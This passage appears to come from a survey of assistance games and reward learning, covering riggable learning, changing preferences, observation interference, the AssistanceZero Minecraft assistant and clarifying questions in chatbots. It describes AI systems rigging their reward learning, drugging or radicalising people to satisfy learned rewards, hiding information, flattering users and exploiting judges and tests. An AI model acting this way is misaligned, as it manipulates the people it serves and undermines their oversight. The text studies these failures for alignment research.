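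Bayes' rule favours whichever hypothesis predicts the behaviour better, even if neither predicts it well. A separate check could catch the problem here. Someone who chose soup 80% of the time would have it on 30 or fewer of 50 evenings only about once in a thousand cases. The robot could therefore work out that its model was wrong, but not what was wrong with it.

A one-shot design fitted to the same evenings makes the same mistake, because it uses the same likelihoods. Interaction helps if it brings in evidence that doesn't depend on the faulty assumption, such as a direct answer. But the robot will ask only if asking has a higher expected value than guessing. If the right dish is worth 10, the wrong one 0, and asking subtracts 1, then at the start guessing is worth 5 and asking is worth 9. After ten evenings, the robot's false confidence raises its estimate for guessing to 9.4, so it no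 longer asks the question whose answer would correct it.

Interaction can also make results worse. In the block task described earlier, when the human wasn't teaching, a robot that expected teaching built the right shape less often than an ordinary robot. An assistant's mistakes can affect its later data. If it starts heating soup before the person has chosen, the person will probably eat more soup, and the assistant may count this as further evidence that they prefer it. Given the same data and the same wrong model, the two designs do equally badly. Which does better after that depends on whether the assistant's extra evidence is better or worse than what it already had.

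### What the person thinks they saw

Human feedback depends on what people believe happened. In an early experiment with human feedback, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose that the system credit such approval to the grasp the person believed they saw.

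In this theory, a person values an outcome by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. The person's rating uses the features they believe are present, which may not be the actual ones. For example, a reviewer gives working code a weight of 3 and a security flaw a weight of −8. The reviewer rates two programs that both work and both have a security flaw. They miss the flaw in the first and rate it 3, but notice the flaw in the second and rate it −5.

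A system that assumes the reviewer sees everything has two conflicting ratings for the same features. The first implies a weight of 0 for flaws and the second a weight of −8, so the system might settle on −4. A system with a correct model of what the reviewer noticed can infer the correct weight from the second program. Without that program, it could infer only that the reviewer likes working code. Any weight for flaws would fit the ratings, including a positive one, which would reward security flaws.

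Nobody has an exact list of what a reviewer believes about every program, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if the ratings leave only one possible way to value the outcomes. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but report no experiments. Such a model would be useful for both designs, since mistaken ratings cause the same problem for a frozen reward fitted to them and an assistant that updates on them.

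### People who are still finding out what they like

An assistance game normally assumes that the human knows θ, but people often don't know whether they like a dish until they try it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study the simplest version of this problem. A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards. In each round, the human suggests an option and the robot decides which one the human gets. The human experiences the reward, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

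If the human already knows what is best and usually suggests it, the robot can choose whatever the human has suggested most often, and the total loss stays finite however long they play. With a human who is still learning, the same robot can keep choosing a worse option forever. Suppose a familiar dish is always worth 0.5, and a new one is worth 1 on 80% of evenings and 0 on the rest. If the first serving of the new dish disappoints, the person goes back to the familiar one. A robot that follows the most common request may soon serve only the familiar dish. The pair then loses 0.3 per evening on average and never learns that the new dish is better.

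The robot can fix this by serving each dish now and then, whatever the person asks for. Chan and colleagues prove that this works if the person most often suggests the option with the best average so far. The robot must keep trying each option, but less and less often, and otherwise follow the person's most common suggestion. The share of evenings with a worse dish then shrinks toward zero.

Someone who learns well alone isn't always the easiest person to help. A simple strategy is to ask for the same thing again after a success and for something else after a failure. A person who follows it without help keeps returning to bad options. But when each result is either a success or a failure, the robot can infer every result from the next request, so it can do as well as if it experienced the rewards itself. The person also has to convey a minimum amount of information. If the robot picks a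 wrong option out of N with probability at most f, the person's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) × log₂N − 1 bits about which option is best. For 16 dishes and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits.

Chan and colleagues then trained robots to help simulated people over 50 rounds with four options. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated person chose | Robot had the right model | Robot assumed the person already knew | Robot assumed the first kind of learner |
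|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Same again after a success, otherwise switch | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Each option as often as it seemed likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Noisy, favouring options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

Even the right model did slight harm with the last kind of person, because that person hardly needed help and the training was only approximate. A robot that assumed the person already knew what they wanted was worse than no help in four of the five cases. Assuming the wrong kind of learner was often harmful too, although the robot trained for the first kind helped all four imperfect learners.

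The same wrong assumption also damaged passive inference, which a one-shot design relies on. In three of the five cases, a system that watched five choices without helping, and assumed that the person already knew the true rewards, ended up with a worse estimate of those rewards than its prior.

The simulated people followed simple rules, and nothing they did changed the situation they faced in the next round. Chan has since said that the setting may be too simple to be interesting and that data from real people would have made the paper stronger. It also isn't obvious how to build human learning into practical algorithms. The paper avoided this problem by training the robots through trial and error. Chan still thinks it is important to model people's mistakes when inferring what they want.

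### Questions that create their own answers

Trying the new dish reveals something that was already true of the person, but people have no preference about some things until someone asks them. In the comments on his forum post *Reward function learning*, Stuart Armstrong points out that when an AI system asks about preferences, the system learns about the person, and at the same time the person learns about themselves and forms new preferences. Armstrong thinks forming new preferences is unavoidable, because people's existing ones are too contradictory and incomplete to use as they are. A system could also manipulate someone this way, and there is no clear line between manipulating people and helping them make up their minds.

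An assistant that assumes the person already knows θ will misinterpret such answers. Armstrong imagines a system that asks someone what they really want. The person says "money", and confirms it when the system checks. If the system assumes people know their own reward, it will take this answer as final and devote itself to making money. A system that treated the answer as a rough first attempt would ask about cases where money doesn't bring the things people usually want it for, such as being rich but despised by everyone.

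One commenter suggested having the system ask whichever question has the highest value of information. Armstrong objected that if some series of questions would end with the person agreeing to be drugged into permanent bliss, such a system would have a reason to look for that series. The commenter replied that a question has no value if the system can already predict the answer. This is true if the system treats the answer only as evidence, but if a "yes" also counts as permission, the system can gain a lot from a "yes" it fully expects.

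### Riggable and influenceable learning

The main example in *Reward function learning* is a household robot that may have been bought for cooking or for washing. There are two pizzas to cook and one splash of mud to clean up, each worth 0.5 if it belongs to the robot's job. The robot loses 0.05 for each turn before it switches itself off. It learns its job from two levers, one for cooking and one for washing, and it can push them itself. If it pushes neither, it gives the two jobs equal weight.

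| Plan | Reward if the job is cooking | Reward if the job is washing | The robot's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook the pizzas and stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cook the pizzas, push the cooking lever and stop | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

Pushing the lever wastes time whichever job is right. The robot still prefers that plan because afterwards it treats cooking as its job and assigns full reward to the pizzas.

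Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call this kind of learning *riggable*. Let e(h) be the average reward function that the robot would have after a complete history h. Learning is *unriggable* if

Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, from any point onwards. The robot can then find out what its job is, but it can't expect to push the result in either direction. With the levers, it can choose the result outright.

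Riggable learning can also make a system avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that could collect money, worth 10 if it was meant to be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if it was meant to be a doctor. It could find out which by asking either parent, and it gave the two careers equal weight until it asked. Each step subtracted 0.1. When both parents would always say "doctor", the agent learned to collect the money without asking either of them. Under its equal weighting this scored 4.9, but by its parents' standard it scored −0.1.

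The learning becomes unriggable if the levers are replaced with the robot's owner, who is equally likely to want cooking or washing. The robot goes to the owner, asks and does the job. If there is also an infant who answers at random, and the robot accepts the first answer it gets from anyone, the learning is still unriggable, because each source is equally likely to say "cook" or "wash". But the robot can choose whom to ask, and it will ask the infant if the infant is closer. In the career example, the agent went to the father because he was closer, although only the mother's answer counted. It expected a reward of 5.2 but got 2.45 on average, and would have got 5.0 by going to the mother.

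A stronger condition rules this out. Learning is *uninfluenceable* if all it does is discover facts about the world that the system can't change:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here μ stands for a possible world and the sum runs over all of them. The history affects the robot's beliefs about which world it is in, but each world already determines the right reward, or at least its probability. "Do what the adult wants", "do what the infant says" and "do the opposite of what the adult wants" all fit this form, so the condition doesn't guarantee that a system learns anything good.

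Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. A system told to maximize the reward that someone will write down in an hour has a reason to write that reward itself. It has no such reason if it is told to maximize the reward the person would have written had the system never been switched on. This method requires designers to specify much more in advance. If the system learns its reward by asking a parent, for example, they have to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for interactive designs, because one of the main reasons to use them is that people can correct the system while it runs.

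### Does a fixed θ solve the problem?

An assistance game seems to avoid rigging. θ is drawn before the first move and nothing the robot does can change it. By Bayes' rule, for any policy π, the robot's expected future probability of θ equals its present one:

Σ P(e | π) × P(θ | e, π) = P(θ)

where e runs over everything it might observe. In the cooking-or-washing example, the robot knows that its own push on a lever is equally likely whatever the owner wants. The push therefore tells it nothing and only wastes turns. Rohin Shah made this argument in an exchange that Armstrong took up in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. Rigging requires one part of a system to exploit another part that knows less, and a single Bayesian planner has no such division.

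Armstrong replies that the assumption moves the difficulty into the prior and the rule for updating it. Suppose a robot knows that someone would refuse heroin if asked now, but would ask for more after being given some. If the robot assumes that the person always knows θ and is trying to communicate it, it must find a reward that explains both facts. One candidate makes heroin bad for people who were asked first and good for people who got it without being asked. Under that reward, the best plan is to give the person heroin before asking. The robot hasn't rigged anything, because it updated correctly on a reward that doesn't change, but it has still drugged the person.

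Designers also can't simply forbid a system to change people's tastes. Someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries might come to love them after a few tries, and most people wouldn't object to a system that gently encouraged that person to try them. Similarly, if a system's objective is for a patient to have a useful operation, but only with consent, it has an incentive to persuade the patient. It therefore needs information about which kinds of persuasion are acceptable, which the assumption that θ is fixed doesn't provide.

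Shah largely agreed. He had argued only that an optimal assistant won't rig its learning relative to its own prior, and had never claimed that writing down an assistance game makes a system safe. He accepted that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" the difference between the heroin and the strawberries. Armstrong said he had misunderstood the original comment.

An earlier forum post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, describes a robot whose first action can include a trick that makes the human pursue one goal instead of another. The robot can treat the human's whole pattern of behaviour as evidence of one complicated reward that was there all along. In theory it is only learning this reward, but in practice it decides which goal the human will pursue, and it will tend to pick the one that is easier to satisfy.

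Because θ is fixed, rigging is therefore a form of misspecification. The heroin robot and the robot that didn't know about the soup tins fail for basically the same reason: they have the wrong model of why people do what they do. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* concludes that a prior over preferences is of little use alone, and that nearly all of the problem is how to update it. Designers need a joint prior over what people want and how they behave. To choose one, they have to make the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be derived from behaviour and a preference for simplicity.

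Armstrong considers interaction slightly safer than one-shot inference, because the person can say "don't give me heroin" before it is too late. He expects this advantage to disappear for a superintelligent system, which could predict what the person would say in every situation. Only the system's assumptions about how behaviour relates to wishes would then matter, and both designs need those. For systems that can't predict people so well, a chance to object still seems very valuable.

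### When preferences change

People's wishes change, sometimes because of the systems they use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed reward parameter θ with one that can change at every step, with probabilities that depend on what the system does. The mathematics then no longer determines which θ should be used to evaluate the result.

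In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes, he rates each further showing at +100. If the system scores every step by what Bob wants at that step, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him whenever it plans over three or more steps. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective.

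Freezing Bob's reward at the start prevents this only if he is a sceptic at that point. If he is already a believer when the system learns his reward, the system will keep him one and convert him back if he changes his mind. Regular retraining may not help, since Bob the believer will ask for the same thing each time. Optimising a frozen reward can also change the person it came from. Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system with his original reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

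An assistance game with a fixed θ also adapts slowly when preferences change. Suppose the person in the first example really had preferred soup, then switched to salad after 50 evenings. At odds of a million to one in favor of soup, the robot would need ten salad evenings in a row to get back to even odds. Until then, it would treat the salad choices as mistakes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts, including these.

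| Whose preferences count | Why it seems reasonable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | They are the one living through it | The system steers them towards wishes that are easy to satisfy |
| The person's at the start | The system seems to gain nothing by changing them | Old wishes become permanent, and the person may still end up changed |
| The person's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is fine if the person approves afterwards |
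| Those they would have had without the system | Preferences can still develop | The system can't help them develop any further, and some bad influence remains |
| All the preferences they could come to have, none of which may prefer that the system had done nothing | Nobody could object | Often the system can only do nothing |

They see standard reinforcement learning from human feedback as close to the third row, because people judge an answer after reading it, so flattery and concealment can earn reward. Making a system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. Converting Bob takes a few steps to produce reward, whereas clickbait produces it immediately and damages the user's trust later, so a shortsighted system chooses clickbait.

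All eight options either allow influence that people might object to or are too cautious to be very useful. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. That seems fair for an assistant about as persuasive as a friend, but it is less reassuring for one that talks to millions of people and can measure what changes their minds.

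### Controlling what the person sees

An assistant can also influence people by limiting what they know, without changing what they want. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which the human and the assistant may each see only part of the state. It defines an action as interference if another available action would have given the human a more informative view.

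An assistant with the same goal as the person may still have reason to hide information from them. By Good's theorem, free information doesn't make a decision worse on average, but the theorem concerns one decision-maker, and here the assistant also learns from the person's choice. Suppose a robot does the shopping and doesn't know whether the person prefers soup or salad. Tonight the fridge display shows that the lettuce has wilted. Anyone who sees it will make soup, so the robot learns nothing about this person's preference. If the robot switches the display off, a person who prefers salad will reach for the lettuce, be annoyed and make soup after all. The robot then knows what to buy for the rest of the month. If a month of better dinners outweighs one annoyance, hiding the information is the best plan by the person's own reward.

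The paper also considers games in which the human can send the assistant messages. In the fridge example, this would remove the reason for hiding anything, because the person could say "I prefer salad, but the lettuce has gone off."

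## Assistants built so far: Minecraft builders and language models

Most of the assistants described so far choose among a few actions and consider a few possible rewards. The assistance games that researchers had first solved by computer had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant that helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, in an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Far more people use language models, which also have to find out what someone wants, but the usual way of training them does little to encourage clarifying questions.

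### The building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each location holds one of ten types of block, counting air. At every step, the human and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The hidden θ is a complete plan of a house. The human sees the plan, while the assistant sees only the world and the human's actions. Both players receive a reward of 1 when either of them correctly places or breaks a block, and −1 when either does so incorrectly.

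The plans come from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues set some of the plans aside for testing. Because real houses have a regular structure, a few human actions can reveal a lot about the rest of the house. How much the assistant needs to know also depends on the task. It can dig a foundation once the human has marked the outline, but to add the final decorations it must know quite specifically what the human wants.

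### Why ordinary training taught the assistant to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human, which turns the game into a hidden-goal POMDP, as explained earlier. They then tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that makes the assistant more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward than expected. The table shows averages over 1,000 games with new houses and a simulated human.

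| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with a memory of earlier steps | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO did so badly because the assistant learns early on that placing and breaking blocks loses reward, so it stops doing both before it has learned anything about houses. An untrained assistant that puts a random type of block in a spot that needs one is right one time in nine. Its average reward is therefore 1/9 − 8/9, or about −0.78, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Noise hides everything else the assistant could learn, because the shared reward also depends on the human's actions, a sensible guess is sometimes wrong for the house in question, and a game can last 1,500 steps.

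The best version of PPO had no memory, got an extra training signal for placing correct blocks, and received reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could be dangerous. An assistant that gets no reward for the human's blocks may have a reason to stop the human from placing them, so that it can place them itself.

### Predicting the goal and then searching

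AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess better than any human. AlphaZero chooses moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many sequences of moves from the current position, focusing on the promising ones. The search requires the resulting state and reward for each move. The building assistant lacks both, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the plan.

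Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network with four outputs. As in AlphaZero, one suggests actions and another estimates future reward. The third gives the probability of each type of block at every location in the finished house, and the fourth gives the probability of each action the human might take next.

In each simulated step, the search picks a promising action for the assistant and draws a human action from the predicted probabilities. It then adds both to the history, and the network uses the longer history to update its prediction of the house. The search calculates the step's reward by averaging over the predicted blocks.

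For example, suppose the network gives an empty spot on the roof a probability of 0.4 for wood, 0.3 for stone and 0.3 for air. Placing wood there is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the assistant should leave the spot alone. If the human then lays wood next to it and the probability of wood rises to 0.8, placing wood is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The search can account for this because the simulated human's actions change the simulated predictions. The assistant can therefore choose to work elsewhere until the human has revealed more, like the robot that made the pie crust before Alice came home.

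After each batch of games, training moves the suggested actions towards those the search favoured and the predictions towards what happened. The training program has access to the true plan of every house, so it can correct the predicted blocks directly instead of relying on the noisy reward. The network overfitted to the most recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. In a separate test, the assistant built 25% of the house with this penalty and 18% without it.

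### Which model of the human works best

The assistant also needs a model of a human to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions. They compared eight models of the human, including the four below. The "prediction error" is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to what real people did.

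| Model of the human | Prediction error | House built alone after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Maximizes reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates the recorded people | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with tree search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximizing models are much too fast and predict real actions badly, even though the PPO version approximates the Boltzmann model. Pure imitation predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. The combined model, piKL, searches for actions that earn reward while staying close to what the imitation model would do. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants, and the two reward-maximizing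 models produced the worst.

With a piKL model as the human, AssistanceZero reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An autocomplete assistant, which predicted the human's next actions without seeing the plan, reduced them only to 240. Fine-tuning this assistant on an expert helper's actions made no real difference (241). Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), partly because people would find it hard to judge whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up. Their results show that AssistanceZero is better than imitation in this game, but not that it is better than RLHF.

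They also ran a study with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. Participants rated the helpfulness of the imitator at 1.7 out of 5 on average, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it would break the others in that row. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, which is a small, practical example of an uncertain assistant accepting correction. But the stakes were low, and the network could represent every plan.

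### Why chatbots rarely ask

In RLHF, people usually compare conversations that differ only in the chatbot's last message. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages a chatbot from asking questions or hedging.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget. If the chatbot guesses and names a popular model, that model suits the user with probability 0.6. The reply is rated 9 if the model suits the user and 3 if it doesn't, for an average of 6.6. Asking about the budget is rated only 4, because that reply doesn't recommend anything. But after the user answers, the chatbot could name a suitable laptop and get 9, minus 1 for the extra effort. Over the whole conversation, asking is worth 8 and guessing is worth 6.6, but training on single replies compares 4 with 6.6 and so favours guessing.

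Chatbots seem to behave this way. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant and measured how often models asked a question first. In their example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications becomes a request for help with "this article".

| Model | Goal unclear | Goal unclear and details missing | Nothing missing |
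|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to ask questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask questions | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Telling the model to ask clarifying questions made it ask much more often, but it asked about complete requests nearly as often as incomplete ones.

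Other tests found similar behaviour. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time, even to ambiguous questions, though Claude models asked for clarification more often than the others. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions than a programming task required. Letting a model reason for longer improved its code but didn't make it ask more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these tests, so the exact rates may have changed. Larger models had no consistent advantage in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that models ask too few questions because of how developers train them, not because they lack ability.

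Models ask more often in long agentic tasks, but the rate varies greatly between them. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. This shows that how often a model asks questions is a poor measure of how good an assistant it is, though it doesn't show that asking did any harm, because the two models differ in many other ways.

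### Training a model to ask

Zhang and colleagues trained the last model in the table with DialogGRPO. A conversation gives the model little information about which of its questions were useful, because the result is only visible at the end. The researchers therefore mapped out many possible conversations before training. At each point, a separate language model that could see the missing information suggested several questions, and a simulated user answered them. If two conversations uncovered the same information in a different order, the researchers treated them as the same point on the map.

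Every question then got its own reward with two parts. The first counted how many new pieces of information the answer provided, up to a limit. The second was the average quality of the final answers the conversation could still lead to, with a small deduction for each further question. Training made the model more likely to choose questions that scored better than the alternatives at the same point. Without the second part, the model still collected information quickly but gave worse final answers, and without the first, it needed more questions to collect the same amount of information.

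When information was missing, the model went from asking for it about 2% of the time to about 90%, without asking much more often when nothing was missing. Its final answers also matched the user's full request better, with scores for the vaguest requests rising from 0.38 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This scoring treats every missing detail as worth finding out, even one that wouldn't change the answer. The test also uses a cooperative simulated user with fixed wishes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may give partial answers, change the subject or form preferences during the conversation, so the reported gains are probably an upper bound.

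Other projects try to judge whether a question is worth asking. The method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Some methods that asked at a similar rate were much less accurate at judging when to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a small model to ask questions about software tasks. As a first check, another model tries to answer each question from the information already provided. If it can, the question is redundant.

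Training a model to interact with users can also leave it asking too little or too much. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) examined two earlier models trained this way. CollabLLM often committed to an approach before finding out what the user was trying to achieve, while STaR-GATE asked unnecessary questions even when the request was explicit. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that answering correctly is still a bottleneck even after the model has received clarification.

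### Where to keep the uncertainty

Developers could instead build the uncertainty into the reward model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* does this by estimating a spread of scores for each reply. A chatbot trained to avoid replies with a wide spread is less likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes, much as worst-case planning kept Alice's robot out of the lava.

Training a chatbot on single replies with an uncertain reward model makes it more cautious but doesn't give it a reason to ask questions. Suppose half of all users want a short explanation and half want a long one. The right length is worth 10 points, the wrong one 0, and a medium length 6 to everyone. Asking which length the user wants subtracts 1 point. The chatbot would learn to give everyone the medium version, because guessing between short and long averages only 5. If it asked first, it would get 9.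 For the chatbot to choose to ask, it needs either to train on conversations that continue after the question or to calculate the value of the question while talking to the user.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, take the second approach. Their system, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game and needs no additional training. A language model writes down several guesses about what the user wants (five in one of the experiments) and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation. To evaluate a question, REVOIR simulates the user's answer under different guesses, updates the weights and estimates how good the best response would then be. It asks only if

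expected reward after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now

This is the same calculation as in the kitchen, except that θ is now a description in ordinary language.

In one experiment, an assistant had to prepare food in a simulated household while respecting preferences it didn't know, such as using non-dairy milk. With a few examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users from those examples and 56.0% for new users. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

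In a second experiment, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested versions that valued clarifying questions by how much uncertainty they removed. With GPT-5.4-mini, these versions answered about as accurately but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. This supports the earlier argument against choosing questions by how many bits of information they provide. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, more reasoning led it to ask fewer questions. It apparently spent the extra effort on improving its answer.

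REVOIR also takes into account that the user may correct it afterwards. If a guess is right 70% of the time, and a correction is as much trouble as a question, then guessing first is on average 30% as much trouble as asking first. In the experiments, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answers, while other methods asked more. Asking less makes sense for an answer in a chat window, but not for the last tomatoes, where the correction would come too late.

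The method has limits. It looks only one question ahead, so it could miss questions that are useful only in combination. In the household task, it asked all its questions before starting work, so it couldn't do the equivalent of making the crust and asking about the filling later. All the experiments used simulated users. The weights are a language model's judgments of how well each guess fits, and they may not behave like accurate probabilities.

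### Training on whole conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to train language models on assistance games directly. The messages would be the actions, the conversation so far would be the state, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real conversations, would play a person who has this task in mind. At the end, another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

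An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the end of the conversation instead of a single reply. It would also gain less by deceiving the user, since the judge or the hidden tests could still catch broken code even if the simulated person believed it worked. The same checks would give it a reason to look for bugs that the person hadn't noticed.

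The proposal still needs a good reward. During training, the judge or set of tests plays the same role as a hand-written reward, and a capable model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge or tests, as coding agents already do. The assistant also learns to help a simulated person rather than a real one. The choice of human model made a large difference in Minecraft, and it may matter even more in conversations, which are much more varied than building houses.

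### What training actually selects for

Rohin Shah, whose team compared assistance with reward learning, thinks assistance games are a great framework but has a more basic doubt about using them with modern AI. In deep learning, training searches possible programs for one that scores well, and the intelligent part is the program, not the search. For an assistance game to make such a system safe, the program itself would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. But developers don't design that program. They can only reward its behaviour on the training examples, and many different programs could produce the same behaviour there, only some of which would reason about human wants under uncertainty.

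For example, one chatbot might ask about the budget because it has inferred that the answer would change its recommendation. Another might have learned to ask about money whenever a user wants a recommendation. The two would be indistinguishable on thousands of shopping requests. But if a user asked for something unfamiliar and dangerous to get wrong, only the first would have a reason to check with the user.

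Some of the results above fit this worry. After training, Laidlaw and colleagues turned off AssistanceZero's tree search, the part of the system that explicitly averages over possible houses. It built just as much of the house without the search (27.3%) as with it (27.0%). Zhang and colleagues tested their trained model on ambiguous factual questions. It asked for clarification on 16.3% of them, up from 1.1% before training but far below the 90% on vague requests like those it had trained on. A second model trained in the same way reached 34.4%. The factual questions involve a different kind of ambiguity, so some drop is unsurprising, but a system that reasoned generally about what it didn't know should have noticed more of them.

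One possible reply is to put the uncertainty outside the learned program, where developers can inspect it, as REVOIR does with its list of weighted guesses and its explicit rule for when to ask. A language model can also write new guesses during the conversation, which the robot gardener cannot do, so a warning about the oak could lead to a guess that includes the tree.

This answers only part of the objection, because a learned program still generates the guesses, weighs them and predicts the user's replies. If that program's model of what people want is wrong, or its output doesn't match its actual guesses, a sound rule for combining them won't help much. Shah says he would be more excited about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. He also expects that anyone trying to ensure that training finds the right kind of program will end up working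 on the same problems as other alignment researchers.

### Helping without inferring a reward

A rival approach tries to give the person more power to act, without trying to work out what they want. *Empowerment* measures how much someone's actions influence what happens later. It is defined as the *mutual information* between the person's action and a future state, which is the uncertainty about that state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

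Suppose the person in the kitchen is equally likely to try to step towards any of four cupboards, but boxes block two of them, so half the time the person stays where they are. The three possible results have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The action determines the result, so the mutual information between action and result is 1.5 bits. If a robot moves the boxes, each action leads to a different cupboard and the mutual information rises to 2 bits, so the robot has helped without knowing which cupboard the person wanted.

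Du and colleagues (2020) estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states varied. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) object that this method is hard to apply to complex environments and doesn't necessarily help people reach the states they want. They use *effective empowerment*, which counts only the influence a person has when behaving as they normally do. A neural network can estimate this from experience without a model of the person's reward. Their method did better than earlier ones in simple test environments and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

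They also prove that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward people achieve, if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that people follow the Boltzmann model, that they can eventually reach every state, and that their rewards are spread evenly over all the states. A kitchen violates the last assumption, since people want dinner much more often than they want flour on the floor. The lower bound also doesn't guarantee that maximizing empowerment maximizes reward. Someone with ingredients on the counter has more possible dinners than someone with a bowl of soup, but a person who wants soup would rather have the soup.

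*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code while someone types. Writing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write that code and stop when there is a real choice to make. The paper's method, Empower, finds these points by cutting an existing program at a random place and using a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to suggest that continuation. For example, if the next four pieces of text have probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With a threshold of 0.7, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

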